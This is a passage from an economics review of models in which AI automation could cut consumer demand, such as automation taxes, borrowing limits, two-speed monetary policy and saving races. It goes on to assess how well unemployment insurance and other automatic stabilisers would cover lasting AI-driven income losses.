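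In one of Falk and Tsoukalas's extensions, better AI widens the gap. If AI also produces more than a person, each firm hopes to take customers from its rivals by automating first, but all of them automate and none gains market share. Falling wages weaken the incentive to automate, but they close the gap only if pay drops nearly to the cost of AI, which would leave workers with little to spend.

### Why they recommend an automation tax

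A tax can charge each firm for the sales other firms lose when it automates. With seven firms, the right tax is six sevenths of $35, or $30 per automated task. Each firm then gains $35 per task and stops at 35, where all seven would stop if they decided together. If the government returns the revenue in equal payments that don't depend on how much each firm automates, the firms also earn the highest joint profit.

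Falk and Tsoukalas find that the other policies they studied don't close the gap:

- A tax on profits takes the same fraction whatever the firm does, so the most profitable choice before tax is still the most profitable one afterwards.
- A universal payment goes to everyone, with or without a job. It raises sales, but by the same amount whether or not a firm automates another task, so firms still automate 65. If higher profits attract new firms, the gap widens.
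- Giving workers a share of profits returns some money to customers. But even if they received all the profits, the gap would shrink only from 30 tasks to about 26.
- Benefits that replace lost wages do narrow it. If workers recovered 65% of their wages instead of 30%, the industry would lose half as much in sales and the gap would fall to 15 tasks.

Benefits narrow the gap by raising the jointly best level of automation, which would go from 35 tasks to 52.5 because each layoff would do less damage. Firms would also automate slightly more, 67.5 tasks instead of 65, because they would lose fewer of their own customers.

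The conclusion that only an automation tax works comes from a comparison that did not include employment subsidies. Paying firms $30 for each task they left with a person would change their choice exactly as the tax would, if the government raised the money through a fixed charge. The two models therefore have more similar policy implications than their conclusions suggest. Unlike a subsidy, an automation tax would raise revenue, but the government would have to measure how much each firm had automated, and firms might move the work abroad.

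Scott Santens, a basic-income campaigner, disputed the finding on universal payments in Forward Future. He argued that Falk and Tsoukalas found no effect on firms' decisions because they had defined a basic income as something that cannot affect them. In his view, a secure income could let people retrain, start a business or wait for a better job, and so recover more of their lost pay. In the model, that would narrow the gap. His criticism of the headline result is fair, and Falk and Tsoukalas themselves warn against applying that result to every kind of basic income. But Santens offers little evidence that the effects he describes would be large. His main example is Alaska's annual dividend, which research found had no effect on total employment.

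A universal payment raises total spending in this model even though it doesn't slow automation. Someone worried about a slump could support it for the added spending alone. Santens makes a related objection to taxing automation as if it were pollution, arguing that the harm comes from workers losing their income, so the government could let automation continue and replace the income.

### What if owners spend their gains?

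The most common objection to stories of this kind is that money saved on wages doesn't vanish, because owners either spend the extra income or save it, and their savings finance investment such as data centres. Albrecht (2026) raised this objection to the Citrini scenario in *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories*, before either model appeared.

In Fornaro and Wolf's model, owners try to save more, but sales fall and they end up saving no more than before. Their saving finances additional investment only if some firm wants to invest more, which may require a lower interest rate. Albrecht's objection is strong while the AI boom lasts and interest rates can fall, but weaker once the boom has ended and rates can't fall further.

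Falk and Tsoukalas tested the objection in their model. If adapting to AI cost nothing, owners in the example would have to spend half of each $70 they saved to replace the $35 of lost sales. When automation saves $40 but reduces sales by $50, owners could not replace the lost sales even if they spent the full $40.

Falk and Tsoukalas find that once adapting has a cost, a gap remains however owners spend their profits. If owners spent half, the seven firms would automate 61 tasks instead of 65, still far above the jointly best 35. But in the model, the money firms spend on adapting is nobody's income, while in reality consultants and software engineers receive it. If they also spent half of it, total sales wouldn't fall and the gap would disappear. The $30 firms pay for AI isn't spent again in the model either, so the model probably overstates the loss of demand.

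How much owners would have to spend depends on how far the labour share falls. In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, Imas works through an extreme case in which workers spend 90 cents of each extra dollar and owners spend 20 cents. People also buy 38 units whatever they earn, which brings output to 100 when the labour share is 60%. AI then cuts the labour share to 5% and prices by 30%. Because people already have most of what they want, the purchases that don't depend on income rise only from 38 to 40 units, and output falls to about 52.

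A smaller fall in the labour share would be easier to offset. If the share fell from 60% to 50%, output would not fall as long as cheaper goods raised that basic spending by about 18%. New products could also raise this spending, and Imas thinks AI would create plenty of them. Imas also expects governments to act well before output shrinks, and concludes that weak demand is more likely to slow growth than to reverse it.

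These calculations leave out investment, but including it wouldn't necessarily keep output from falling. In the extreme case, investment would have to rise from 15% of output to more than half to keep output at 100. If interest rates couldn't fall far enough to raise investment that much, output would drop to about 37, because firms with few customers would also stop replacing their machines.

Imas describes a model by Seth Benzell and colleagues in which automation lowers wages so much that young people save too little to maintain the economy's stock of machines. In one simulation, national income first rises by 7.8% and then falls to 4.2% below where it started. The remedy in this model is more saving, rather than the increase in owners' spending that would help in the other models.

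### What if prices fall?

Cheaper goods let people buy more with the income they have left. Marginal Revolution's *Is there an aggregate demand problem in an AGI world?* (2026) argues that AI would bring so many attractive products that people would want to spend. It also argues that falling prices would make their savings worth more, and that prices would fall further if unemployment rose. The post asks where AI companies' revenue would come from if most people couldn't afford to buy things. Citadel Securities, quoted in Fortune (2026), similarly argued that higher productivity lowers costs and raises real income.

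Fornaro and Wolf accept that AI raises what the economy can produce, but they dispute that prices and wages adjust quickly enough for people to buy it all. Falling prices can reduce spending when interest rates are stuck at zero. If people expect prices to fall by 3% over the next year, their cash will buy about 3% more by then, so some will delay purchases. New products would have to be appealing enough to outweigh the gain from waiting.

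The objection is stronger against Falk and Tsoukalas's model, because prices in it already fall far enough for everything produced to be sold. In the basic version, AI and people produce the same amount per task, so automation doesn't change output. Customers spend less money and buy the same goods at lower prices. Firms' profits fall and displaced workers can afford less, but people who keep their wages can afford more. Total spending therefore falls without the fall in production that defines a recession. Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge that their figures understate what consumers gain when AI is more productive than people.

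### What if displaced workers find other jobs?

Albrecht also expects displaced workers to move to other work, even if AI becomes better at everything. Suppose AI is 100 times as good as people at coding and ten times as good at personal care. Using AI to replace one hour of a carer's work means giving up coding that would take a person ten hours. A person who does that hour of care gives up only one hour of coding, so total output is higher if people do the care. This is a good argument that some paid work will remain, but the pay could be low. In Fornaro and Wolf's model, demand depends on the labour share, and a coder who becomes a carer at half the salary recovers only half of the lost income.

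Falk and Tsoukalas's result depends heavily on how well new jobs pay. Their example assumes workers recover 30% of their lost wages, but displaced workers in the Pennsylvania study had recovered about 75% after five years. At 75%, the gap between actual and jointly best automation would be about 11 tasks instead of 30, and the right tax about $11 instead of $30. If new jobs paid more than the old ones, firms would automate too little, and the government should subsidise automation instead.

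Workers fare worse in the first years after a layoff than in the fifth, and those displaced by AI could face more competition for jobs than displaced workers in Pennsylvania did. But the size of the recommended tax depends heavily on a number that nobody yet knows for AI. In the model in Bayraktar's *The Demand Externality of Automation*, markets set wages and households can save by owning part of firms' capital. Under these assumptions, automation can be either beneficial or excessive.

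Falk and Tsoukalas also leave out the central bank. If it could keep total spending steady by lowering interest rates, one firm's layoffs would not reduce firms' total sales, and the demand-based case for the tax would largely disappear. The tax would then only slow a technology that makes the economy more productive. Their argument is therefore strongest when interest rates are already near zero and the legislature won't act.

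### Has either process begun?

Falk and Tsoukalas suggest looking for falling profits in industries where many firms are replacing workers at once, since cheaper production would normally raise profits. They name customer support, software services and the back offices of banks as places to start, but they don't claim that displacement has yet been large enough to produce the effect.

So far, AI has added to demand. The BIS, the international organisation of central banks, says the AI boom has supported global growth through investment, trade and share prices. This is compatible with Fornaro and Wolf's model, in which investment surges first and weak consumption becomes a problem only after the surge ends.

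The lack of a clear effect on jobs is weaker evidence against AI displacing workers than it seems. Meng and Chen (2026), in *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?*, re-estimated two comparisons of American employment in occupations with more and less exposure to AI. Workers say that AI saves them between 1.4% and 2.2% of their working hours. Neither comparison could rule out that employers had reduced employment by the full amount of time saved.

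## Models in which slow adjustment or expectations drive the outcome

In the two slump models, workers' expectations hardly matter because workers spend whatever they earn. In four other models, the outcome depends on how quickly people can change jobs or on what they think AI will do to their income. One of the four produces unemployment and another produces a collapse in consumer spending, but none produces a self-reinforcing slump.

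### Displaced workers who cannot borrow

In the model in *Inefficient Automation* (Beraja and Zorzi, 2024), changing occupation takes time. When firms automate an occupation, pay there falls. Its workers can leave, but chances to move come only occasionally, a move may involve a spell of unemployment, and their skills are worth less in the new job. Their income drops and later partly recovers, so they would like to borrow in the meantime, but they can't.

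Firms decide how fast to automate by comparing costs and profits at the market interest rate, which reflects how lenders value income now and later. Displaced workers need money now much more than lenders do. Suppose a displaced worker will earn 50 this period and 80 the next, and faster automation would reduce the first amount by 10 and raise the second by 11. If the interest rate is zero, the worker gains 1 overall and, with a loan, could spend 65.5 in each period instead of 65. Without a loan, the worker spends 40 and then 91 instead of 50 and then 80, which is worse if satisfaction is the logarithm of spending, as in the earlier example of precautionary saving. Firms ignore this loss, so they automate too fast.

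The example covers only the timing of income. In the model, displaced workers also lose on average while other workers gain. Beraja and Zorzi set up their calculation so that the government has no reason to redistribute, and they still find that it should tax automation.

The model starts in 1980, when 56% of US workers had routine jobs. About 10% of workers change occupation each year. Those who move are unemployed for nearly four months on average, and their first move permanently lowers their productivity by 18%. Pay in automated occupations ends up 36% below pay elsewhere, and half the gap opens within 15 years.

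The best tax on automation investment in this model starts at about 5%, rises to roughly 7% over a decade and is close to zero by year 25. With the tax, it takes 22 years instead of 16 to complete half of the eventual automation. The effects on welfare are as follows:

| Group | Change in welfare |
|---|---|
| Workers in automated occupations | +0.80% |
| Other workers | −0.19% |
| People who start work later | −0.08% |
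| Everyone | +0.20% |

A gain of 0.80% is equivalent to spending 0.80% more throughout life, or $400 a year for somebody who spends $50,000. This is modest, but the 2022 version of *Inefficient Automation* put the overall gain at 4%, so the size depends heavily on details of the model. The gain was larger when the model assumed that the pay gap opened faster than it did after 1980, which is relevant if AI displaces people faster than earlier machines did.

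### Why slower automation helps even with generous benefits

The model already includes unemployment benefits that replace 40% of pay and a progressive income tax under which a 10% fall in pay reduces take-home pay by about 8%. In the 2022 version, slowing automation brought important gains even with generous social insurance.

Unemployment benefits help during the few months between jobs, but pay in the old occupation keeps falling for decades, and workers still in it get no benefits. Slower automation raises pay for all of these workers in the early years, when they need it most, and the government doesn't have to identify them.

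Large enough payments to displaced workers would work better than a tax, because they would remove the need to borrow. But Beraja and Zorzi doubt that governments could identify everyone who needed the payments. They also calculate the cost of topping up wages in automated occupations to give workers the same benefit as slower automation. The supplements would have a present value of about $19,000 for the average worker, or $1.1 trillion in total. Even if the government taxed other workers by as much as slower automation would cost them, it would be about $920 billion short. The United States budgeted $551 million in 2022 for its programme for workers who lose their jobs to foreign trade. Spending that much every year would have a present value of $27.6 billion, a fortieth of the cost of the wage supplements.

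### Does the borrowing limit fit workers exposed to AI?

This model probably does not fit established professionals very well. Beraja and Zorzi themselves point out that AI for processing language tends to affect skilled, better-paid workers, who can borrow more easily than the cashiers and drivers that other machines displace. These workers can also draw on savings instead of borrowing.

A bigger problem for the argument about AI is that people want to borrow only if they expect their income to recover. If workers are right to think that AI has permanently ended their earning power, this reason for slowing automation disappears. The government might still want to slow it for reasons of fairness, to protect the people who lose.

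The model also implies that displaced workers' spending rises again as they settle into new occupations. Hendren found that Americans' food spending did not recover in the four years after they became unemployed. Food is only part of what people buy, but the finding suggests that the gain from slowing automation could be smaller than the model predicts.

Young workers have had little time to save, so the borrowing limit is more realistic for them. But new workers in the model can choose any occupation, so they can avoid those that firms are automating. If employers cut entry-level hiring in many occupations at once, the model would understate the harm to young people.

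It also assumes that automation doesn't change how often workers get a chance to move. *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (Bayraktar, 2026) shows how much this kind of assumption can matter. In one scenario, automation makes it harder for low-skilled workers to become high-skilled, makes old equipment obsolete and benefits few owners. Consumption is then permanently lower than it would be without automation. If AI instead helps workers move up, and nothing else in the scenario changes, consumption and output are substantially higher. Nobody has yet measured which assumption is closer to the truth for AI.

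### One interest rate for two kinds of industry

Even if displaced workers could borrow freely, they might be unable to find work. *Monetary Policy in an AI-Driven Two-Speed Economy* (Brault, Haghighi and Yang, July 2026), a Bank of Canada staff paper, divides the economy into a sector that adopts AI and one that doesn't. The AI-adopting sector has 30% of workers and receives 30% of spending. Prices adjust slowly, wages cannot fall at first, and workers cannot move between sectors.

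The paper compares two versions of a permanent change in technology. In one, AI makes workers 3% more productive at the tasks they already do. In the other, AI takes over some of their tasks, raising the share done by machines from 30% to 34%. Both would raise the sector's output by the same amount if everyone kept a job. But both cause unemployment, because firms need fewer workers per unit of output and sales don't grow enough to make up for it.

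The central bank can raise spending by cutting interest rates, but it can't choose where the money goes. If banks and law firms are the ones adopting AI, they receive only 30 cents of each extra dollar. The other 70 cents goes to businesses such as restaurants and builders, which already employ everyone available and can only raise their prices. The central bank therefore has to choose between unemployment in one sector and inflation in the other:

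| | AI makes workers more productive | AI takes over tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Interest rate cut needed for full employment | 1.48 points | 3.34 points |
| Price rise this implies in the other sector | about 1.4% | about 3.3% |

Automating tasks causes more unemployment partly because every firm wants more machines at once. The supply of machines is fixed in the short run, so their price rises, and firms charge more and sell less. In this model, the extra cost destroys more jobs because machines remain the cheaper way to do the automated tasks. Citadel Securities argued instead that costly computing would protect jobs. The effect would be weaker, and might disappear, if firms could get new machines quickly.

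When AI makes workers more productive, prices in their sector fall. If that sector made up 70% of the economy, the central bank could restore full employment with overall inflation at or below zero. It would still need the same interest rate cut, and prices in the other sector would still rise, so a central bank that watched only overall inflation might miss the strain.

In this model, the most useful thing governments can do is help workers change sectors. If workers could do so at no cost, the interest rate cut needed when AI takes over tasks would shrink from 3.34 percentage points to 1.05. Brault and colleagues recommend combining lower interest rates with retraining and subsidies for changing sectors. They warn that low rates alone could delay moves by keeping workers in a sector that needs fewer of them.

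Cash benefits would have the same weakness as a rate cut, since recipients would spend most of the money in the other sector. A wage subsidy for the sector adopting AI would be better targeted, but Brault and colleagues don't model one.

The model is of little use for studying fear of job loss, because all workers belong to one household that shares its income and expects total spending to return to its old level in the next period. Total spending doesn't fall unless the central bank raises interest rates. The model therefore shows that AI can cause unemployment without a fall in spending, a possibility missing from the argument in five premises.

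### When people expect AI to make them richer

That argument also assumes that people who look ahead expect a loss. In *The impact of artificial intelligence on output and inflation*, BIS economists Aldasoro, Doerr and colleagues (2024) study what happens if people expect a gain instead. They use American data on what industries buy from each other. In their model, AI raises productivity growth in every industry for ten years, and by more in industries such as finance, where it can help with more of the work.

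Suppose the 45-year-old earning $80,000 learns that AI will raise their pay by 10% in ten years, and that the raise will last until retirement. Under the permanent income formula, this worker immediately starts spending about $2,200 more a year. If they expected a 10% pay cut instead, they would reduce their spending by the same amount. A worker who foresaw neither would keep their spending unchanged for ten years.

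If households and firms in the model foresee the gains, consumer spending and inflation rise before the economy can produce much more. Investment takes longer to pick up because households are consuming more. If they don't foresee the gains, spending rises gradually, production grows faster than demand at first, and inflation falls. The central bank then cuts interest rates, and later raises them above their starting level as higher incomes increase demand. As in the first case, the St. Louis Fed's *Can AI Optimism Raise Inflation?* finds that good news about future productivity raises output growth and inflation before productivity itself changes.

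In the model, either everyone foresees the gains from AI or nobody does. In the policy brief *Artificial intelligence, labour markets and inflation* (2024), Aldasoro and colleagues judge the unforeseen case more likely, based on earlier technologies of this kind. The economy of late 2026 doesn't fit either case neatly. The BIS considers AI's effects on supply still uncertain, yet investment is already booming, as if firms foresaw large gains that many households did not. The model can't produce that mixture.

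Some workers expect to gain from AI and others expect to lose, and their reactions may not cancel out even if the expected gains and losses are equal. A worker who expects a pay cut in ten years can start saving today, but one who expects a raise and has no savings can't spend more now without borrowing. Borrowing limits therefore make total spending lower than it would be if every worker held the average expectation.

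People may also expect AI to replace many jobs without expecting a weak economy. When Aoki and colleagues led Japanese workers to expect more job replacement, the workers also came to expect higher inflation, apparently because they expected more investment. The same experiment had no significant effect on Americans' inflation expectations.

The model relies mainly on the central bank to stabilise the economy. However, the policy brief adds that demand would be weaker if displaced workers took a long time to find new jobs, or if some became permanently unemployable. Governments might then have to spend more on support.

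### Saving to secure a share of AI

*Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models households that expect AI to take over all paid work but don't know when. The income that workers used to earn will then go to whoever controls the AI, and richer households will control more of it. In the main version, a household 10% richer than average gets a 10% larger share.

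Suppose households will share the income from AI's work in proportion to their wealth. The average household owns $200,000 and will receive $60,000 a year. A household that saves an extra $20,000 will receive $66,000 a year once AI arrives. That is a 30% annual return on the extra savings, so every household tries to earn it. But if they all save an extra $20,000, average wealth rises to $220,000 and each household still receives $60,000 a year, even though they have all cut their spending.

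In the simulations, households begin by saving about 80% of the economy's output. The one-year interest rate rises to about 10% or 16%, depending on which forecasts of AI's arrival households believe, compared with about 3% if everyone were going to receive an equal share.

In this model, households demand a much higher interest rate to lend their money, because only the capital a household owns counts towards its share of AI's work, and lending means giving up part of that share. More saving still lowers the return on machines and buildings. Workers who put money in the bank only in case they lose their jobs would instead push interest rates down, as more saving usually does.

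Consumer spending collapses in this model, but total spending does not, because households invest all their savings in new capital. Maresca accepts that a saving rate of 80% is extreme. The model gives all households the same beliefs, taken from people who follow AI closely, and most real households probably don't share them. Many real households also have no spare income to compete with. The model assumes the link between wealth and future AI income without explaining how it would arise. If people could secure part of that income by buying stock in AI companies now, the competition might mainly raise stock prices.

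The result reverses if households expect equal shares. They then expect faster growth and don't fear for their income, so they save less and, for the first 5 to 12 years, consume more than the economy produces by letting its capital run down. Maresca does not study fiscal policy, but this result suggests that a government could raise consumer spending by promising to share AI's income equally. Spending could rise years before the government paid anything out, but only if people believed the promise.

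### How the models compare

The table sets these four models beside the two slump models.

| Model | Who expects what | Does total spending fall? | What makes the loss last | Which policy works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fornaro and Wolf | Workers' expectations don't matter; firms expect weak sales | Yes, unless interest rates fall enough | A permanently lower labour share | Lower interest rates; employment subsidies |
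| Falk and Tsoukalas | Firms foresee the lost sales but count only their own | Yes, in money terms | Displaced workers recover only part of their pay | A tax on automation |
| Beraja and Zorzi | Displaced workers expect a partial recovery | No | Slow moves between occupations and lower pay afterwards | A temporary tax on automation |
| Brault and colleagues | Households expect total spending to return to its old level | No, unless interest rates rise | Unemployment lasts while wages can't fall and workers can't move | Lower interest rates and help with changing sector |
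| Aldasoro and colleagues | Everyone expects to gain, or nobody foresees the gains | No | The model has no lasting loss of income | Interest rates that follow inflation |
| Maresca | Households expect AI to replace all work and wealth to decide their share | No, but consumer spending does | Wealth when AI arrives fixes each household's share | A credible promise of equal shares |

Economists would need to observe what people in exposed occupations spend in the years before and after AI changes their income to tell most of these models apart. If workers spend more before a raise arrives, they expect to gain, as in the model by Aldasoro and colleagues. Workers who cut back while their pay is still intact are preparing for a loss. If interest rates also rise in that case, this would favour Maresca's explanation over simple fear.

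If workers' spending falls only when their income does and then stays low, the slump models fit best. If it rises again as they settle into other occupations, the model by Beraja and Zorzi fits better. The trade-off that Brault and colleagues describe would appear as rising prices in industries that use little AI while unemployment rises in those that use a lot.

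## What existing stabilisers replace, for whom and for how long

If AI caused lasting job losses, existing taxes and benefits would adjust before any legislature acted. Governments designed many of them for recessions, but some support a household for as long as its income stays low.

### Four ways stabilisers can work

The usual explanation of stabilisers is that they support households' disposable income, meaning income after taxes and benefits. *The role of automatic stabilizers in the U.S. business cycle* (McKay and Reis, 2015) adds three other channels. Stabilisers move money to people who spend more of it. They insure people against bad luck, so they save less as a precaution. They also change incentives to work, because a progressive tax takes a smaller share of an extra dollar in a recession than in a boom.

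McKay and Reis built a model of the US economy to measure these channels. In it, a fifth of households own the firms, and the rest can lose their jobs and have only modest savings. An extra dollar raises spending by about 48 cents for a low-skilled person living on poverty benefits, but by only 3 cents for a highly skilled worker with a job. Taxing the skilled worker $100 and giving it to the low-skilled person therefore raises their combined spending by about $45.

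McKay and Reis then weakened the stabilisers and recorded how much the variance of output and consumption changed. Variance measures the size of economic swings, and a 6% rise in variance means the typical swing is about 3% larger.

| Change to the stabilisers | Variance of output | Variance of consumption |
|---|---|---|
| Sales, property and corporate tax rates a tenth lower | −1.0% | −1.0% |
| A flat income tax instead of a progressive one | +0.2% | −6.7% |
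| Unemployment and poverty benefits 80% lower | +6.0% | −1.3% |
| All of these, with steadier budget deficits | −2.3% | +12.3% |

Supporting disposable income did almost nothing to stabilise output. Even in a version of the model where four fifths of people spend everything they receive, cutting benefits made output slightly steadier but consumption much less steady. Work incentives hardly mattered either, because most workers face a similar tax rate on their next dollar in good and bad years.

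Redistribution and insurance did more. When McKay and Reis gave everyone in their model full private insurance, which removes both channels, cutting benefits no longer made output more volatile. Insurance also leads people to save less because they feel safe, which leaves them with less to draw on in a recession. That is why consumption became slightly steadier when benefits were cut.

Stabilisers have so little effect overall because the central bank in the model already does most of the stabilising. When McKay and Reis made the central bank respond weakly to inflation, weakening all the stabilisers raised the variance of output by 14%. They also simulated a slump in which interest rates hit zero. Consumption fell by about 6% with the present stabilisers and 8% with weaker ones. Among the less wealthy households, it fell by 10% with the present stabilisers and 15% with weaker ones.

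Automatic stabilisers would therefore be most useful when interest rates can't fall any further, which is the situation Fornaro and Wolf worry about. But in McKay and Reis's model, shocks fade and unemployment doesn't depend on demand, so the model leaves out both permanent losses and the loop in which fear of job loss leads to more layoffs.

### How much of a loss taxes and benefits absorb

*Automatic stabilizers and economic crisis* (Dolls, Fuest and Peichl, 2012) simulated two shocks to household incomes. When all incomes fell by the same percentage, taxes and benefits absorbed 38% of the loss in the EU and 32% in the US. When the loss fell on people who became unemployed, taxes and benefits absorbed 47% in the EU and 34% in the US.

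Unemployment benefits explain most of the second gap. Under the rules in force in 2008, benefits alone absorbed 19% of the loss in Europe and 7% in the US, according to Dolls, Fuest and Peichl's earlier summary, *Automatic stabilisers and the economic crisis in Europe and the US* (2010). The share of the unemployment shock absorbed varied widely by country, from 82% in Denmark and 62% in Germany to 31% in Italy and 23% in Estonia.

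Bornukova and Riera Mallol (2026) simulated unemployment shocks in all 27 EU countries and found a similar average of 44%, with a range from 17% in Bulgaria to 61% in Belgium. Taxes and social security contributions provided 70% of this protection and benefits 30%. Taxes protected the richest fifth most, and benefits protected people on low incomes most.

A household can have a high absorption figure and still be poorly protected. Under a flat 30% tax, a worker who loses $1,000 of pay pays $300 less tax, so the tax absorbs 30% of the loss. But if the worker's pay drops by a fifth, so does their take-home pay. The government loses that $300 in revenue, and the lower tax bill supports demand only if the government keeps spending as before.

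Governments may offset automatic stabilisers when deficits persist. Dolls, Fuest and colleagues found in *Fiscal Consolidation and Automatic Stabilization* that automatic and deliberate policy changes together absorbed 48% of income shocks in the euro area in 2008, but 24% in 2011. In McKay and Reis's model, stabilisers make output more volatile if the government raises tax rates to pay for the resulting deficits.

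Stabilisers cushion demand less than they cushion income. In the 2012 study, Dolls and colleagues estimated that they stabilise demand by up to 30% of the shock in the EU and 20% in the US. They assumed that only liquidity-constrained households change their spending when their income changes, so if half of households are constrained, a 40% tax stabilises only 20% of demand. That assumption is reasonable for a temporary loss. After a lasting one, households that can borrow also cut their spending, but they cut it by less if their taxes fall for good too. Income taxes could therefore support demand more against lasting losses than these estimates suggest, while benefits that soon end would support it less.

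### US unemployment insurance under current rules

Each state runs its own unemployment insurance within federal rules. Workers generally qualify if they earned enough in insured work over a 12-month period, lost their job through no fault of their own and are looking for another, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Unemployment Insurance* (2026). Most states replace half of a worker's previous weekly wage up to a maximum, and most pay for up to 26 weeks. The average payment was $475 a week in the year to February 2026.

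Employers fund unemployment benefits through payroll taxes, and an employer's tax rate rises as more of its former workers claim. Firms therefore pay a little for layoffs, somewhat as they would under Falk and Tsoukalas's automation tax, but pay nothing when they don't replace workers who leave.

A worker on $120,000 earns about $2,308 a week. Under the rules in the U.S. Department of Labor's *Significant Provisions of State Unemployment Insurance Laws Effective January 2026* (2026), a layoff would bring this worker the following benefits, before tax:

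| State | Weekly benefit | Share of pay replaced in month 3 | Share of pay replaced in month 12 | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington | $1,152 | 50% | 0% | $29,952 |
| Mississippi | $235 | 10% | 0% | $6,110 |

Florida pays slightly more per week than Mississippi, $275, but for 12 weeks at most, so the total there is no more than $3,300.

When unemployment is high, a federal-state programme called Extended Benefits provides additional weeks of unemployment benefits. Every state must use one trigger for starting these extra weeks and can adopt others. Some triggers use the insured unemployment rate, which counts only people claiming benefits, and some use the ordinary unemployment rate, which counts everyone without a job who is looking for one.

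| Trigger | Rate needed | Required rise | Extra weeks, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required in every state | Insured rate of 5% | 20% above the average for the same period in the past two years | 13 |
| Optional | Insured rate of 6% | None | 13 |
| Optional | Ordinary rate of 6.5% | 10% above the same period in either of the past two years | 13 |
| Optional | Ordinary rate of 8% | 10% above the same period in either of the past two years | 20 |

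States with short benefits also get shorter extensions. The basic extension is the smaller of 13 weeks and half the state's regular maximum, according to CBPP's *How Many Weeks of Unemployment Compensation Are Available?*, so a state with a 12-week maximum adds only six weeks. Even the longest extension would end in week 46 for the worker in Washington or Mississippi, leaving them with nothing in month 12. No state has paid extended benefits for any period of unemployment since April 2022.

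Denmark's benefits can last two years, so a worker there could still be receiving them in month 12. But Denmark also caps the payments, so someone on the equivalent of $120,000 would recover a much smaller share of their pay than a low-paid worker. Dolls and colleagues' figure of 82% for Denmark is an average for people who lose their jobs. It may be out of date, as Bornukova and Riera Mallol found no EU country above 61%.

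### Four mismatches with AI displacement

**Unemployment benefits end before a lasting income loss does.** People whose occupation is shrinking may need more than six months to find work, particularly if they have to retrain, and recipients' spending falls sharply when benefits run out. Dynan and colleagues point out that benefits also stop when people take a new job, even if it pays much less.

**Benefit caps mean that better-paid workers recover little of their pay.** The maximum benefit applies to anyone who earned more than about $24,400 a year in Mississippi, or about $119,700 in Washington. At the national average payment of $475 a week, a worker who earned $120,000 a year would recover 21% of their pay. This may do little harm to demand at first if they live on savings. But if they expect a lasting loss and cut spending at once, the capped benefit offsets very little of the cut.

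**People who are never hired usually get nothing.** Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the employment gap among young workers in exposed occupations comes mainly from reduced hiring, and a graduate who has never worked has no earnings record on which to base a claim. Most of the roughly 16.5 million Americans who were self-employed in 2025 do not qualify for unemployment insurance either, according to Equitable Growth's *What happens to U.S. workers without access to Unemployment Insurance*. These workers include freelancers whose clients may be switching to AI. Congress covered many of them during the pandemic, but only temporarily.

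Even among people counted as unemployed, many don't qualify for unemployment insurance or don't claim it. Between 1996 and 2016, the average share of unemployed people who qualified ranged from 30.5% in Alaska to 70.3% in New Hampshire, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Unemployment Insurance Eligibility, Replacement and Takeup Rates across the U.S* (2026). The share of those who claimed ranged from 45% to 88%. If 60% qualify and two thirds of them claim, 40% of the unemployed receive benefits. The simulations of how much stabilisers absorb also leave out people who are never hired, because they have no previous pay to lose.

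**Benefit extensions depend on unemployment, and mostly on whether it is rising.** People who stop looking for work or take a worse job no longer count as unemployed in the statistics. Extended Benefits can also push people into worse jobs, because claimants lose the money if they turn down "any work within such individual's capabilities".

The insured rate can also miss much ordinary unemployment. In February 2026, 7.57 million Americans were unemployed but only 1.85 million were receiving state benefits, according to *UI Benefits Have Not Kept Up with the Rise in Unemployment* (2026), by the workers' advocacy group NELP. If the share receiving benefits stayed the same, unemployment would have to reach about 20% before the insured rate reached the 5% needed for the required trigger. That share normally rises in a recession, when more of the unemployed have just lost a job, but in Florida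 the unemployment rate rose from 3.4% to 4.3% during 2025 while the number of people on benefits fell by 12.8%.

Most of the triggers also compare unemployment with earlier years, so they turn off if it stays high. Suppose the rate jumps from 4% to 10% and stays there. In the third year it is no higher than in either of the previous two, so a state relying on the ordinary rate must stop its extension. All its extended payments then end at once, even for people partway through their extra weeks.

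If displacement is slow, unemployment might never rise fast enough to trigger extended benefits. In Dynan and colleagues' lasting-displacement scenario, unemployment rises by 2 percentage points over 30 years and participation falls by 4. Starting from about 4.5%, the unemployment rate would reach 6.5% only at the end, and it would never be more than about 3% higher than two years earlier. The triggers require a rise of at least 10%, so about 10 million fewer people could be in work without triggering any extra weeks of benefits.

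Congress has often acted when the triggers did not activate. It has extended benefits nine times in response to recessions, according to Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era*. Each extension needed a vote, though, and legislators might react more slowly to people gradually leaving the workforce than to a sudden recession.

### Support that lasts as long as the loss

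Income tax has none of these time limits and stays lower for as long as income does. Workers don't have to apply for the reduction or prove that AI caused their job loss. Because the reduction lasts, a household that plans ahead can count on it when deciding how much to spend.

The worker on $120,000 shows how much the tax system could contribute. Suppose that this worker has 20 working years left and claims benefits for six months, and that tax falls by 32 cents for each dollar of income lost, in line with the estimate for a general fall in US incomes. At a 3% discount rate, benefits and lower taxes together would cover these shares of the lost pay:

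| What happens after the layoff | Lost pay | Covered in Washington | Covered in Mississippi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six months without work, then the old salary again | $60,000 | 66% | 39% |
| Six months without work, then 20% less until retirement | about $404,000 | 37% | 33% |

Washington's far more generous benefits replace half of the pay lost in a temporary loss but only 7% in a lasting one, where most of the offset comes from lower taxes.

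Means-tested benefits, which go only to people with low incomes, can also continue for years. In the US, safety-net programmes such as food stamps and disability payments cost an average of 1.02% of GDP between 1988 and 2007, compared with 0.33% for unemployment benefits, according to McKay and Reis. In 2025, Congress made deep cuts to food assistance and Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. In the EU, unemployment benefits have shrunk over the past decade while social assistance and housing benefits have grown. That shift may help poor households with lasting losses, but it does little for a professional whose new salary is too high to qualify.

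Even benefits that end soon can prevent immediate spending cuts, because households without savings spend the money whatever they expect their future income to be. A worker who finds another job before the benefits end may avoid the deep cuts that others make when the payments stop. But Dolls and colleagues caution that stabilisers can delay adjustments that people will have to make anyway after a permanent shock.

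Current systems therefore cover a lasting pay cut better than a lasting loss of work. If the worker on $120,000 never earned again, benefits would replace less than 2% of the lost pay even in Washington. The worker would owe no tax on earnings, but that would not give them an income. The years without work would also reduce their Social Security pension. Once the benefits ended, the household would depend on savings, a partner's pay and any means-tested support it could get. A young person who was never hired would be in that position from the start, and would probably have no savings.

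## Policies designed for lasting income losses

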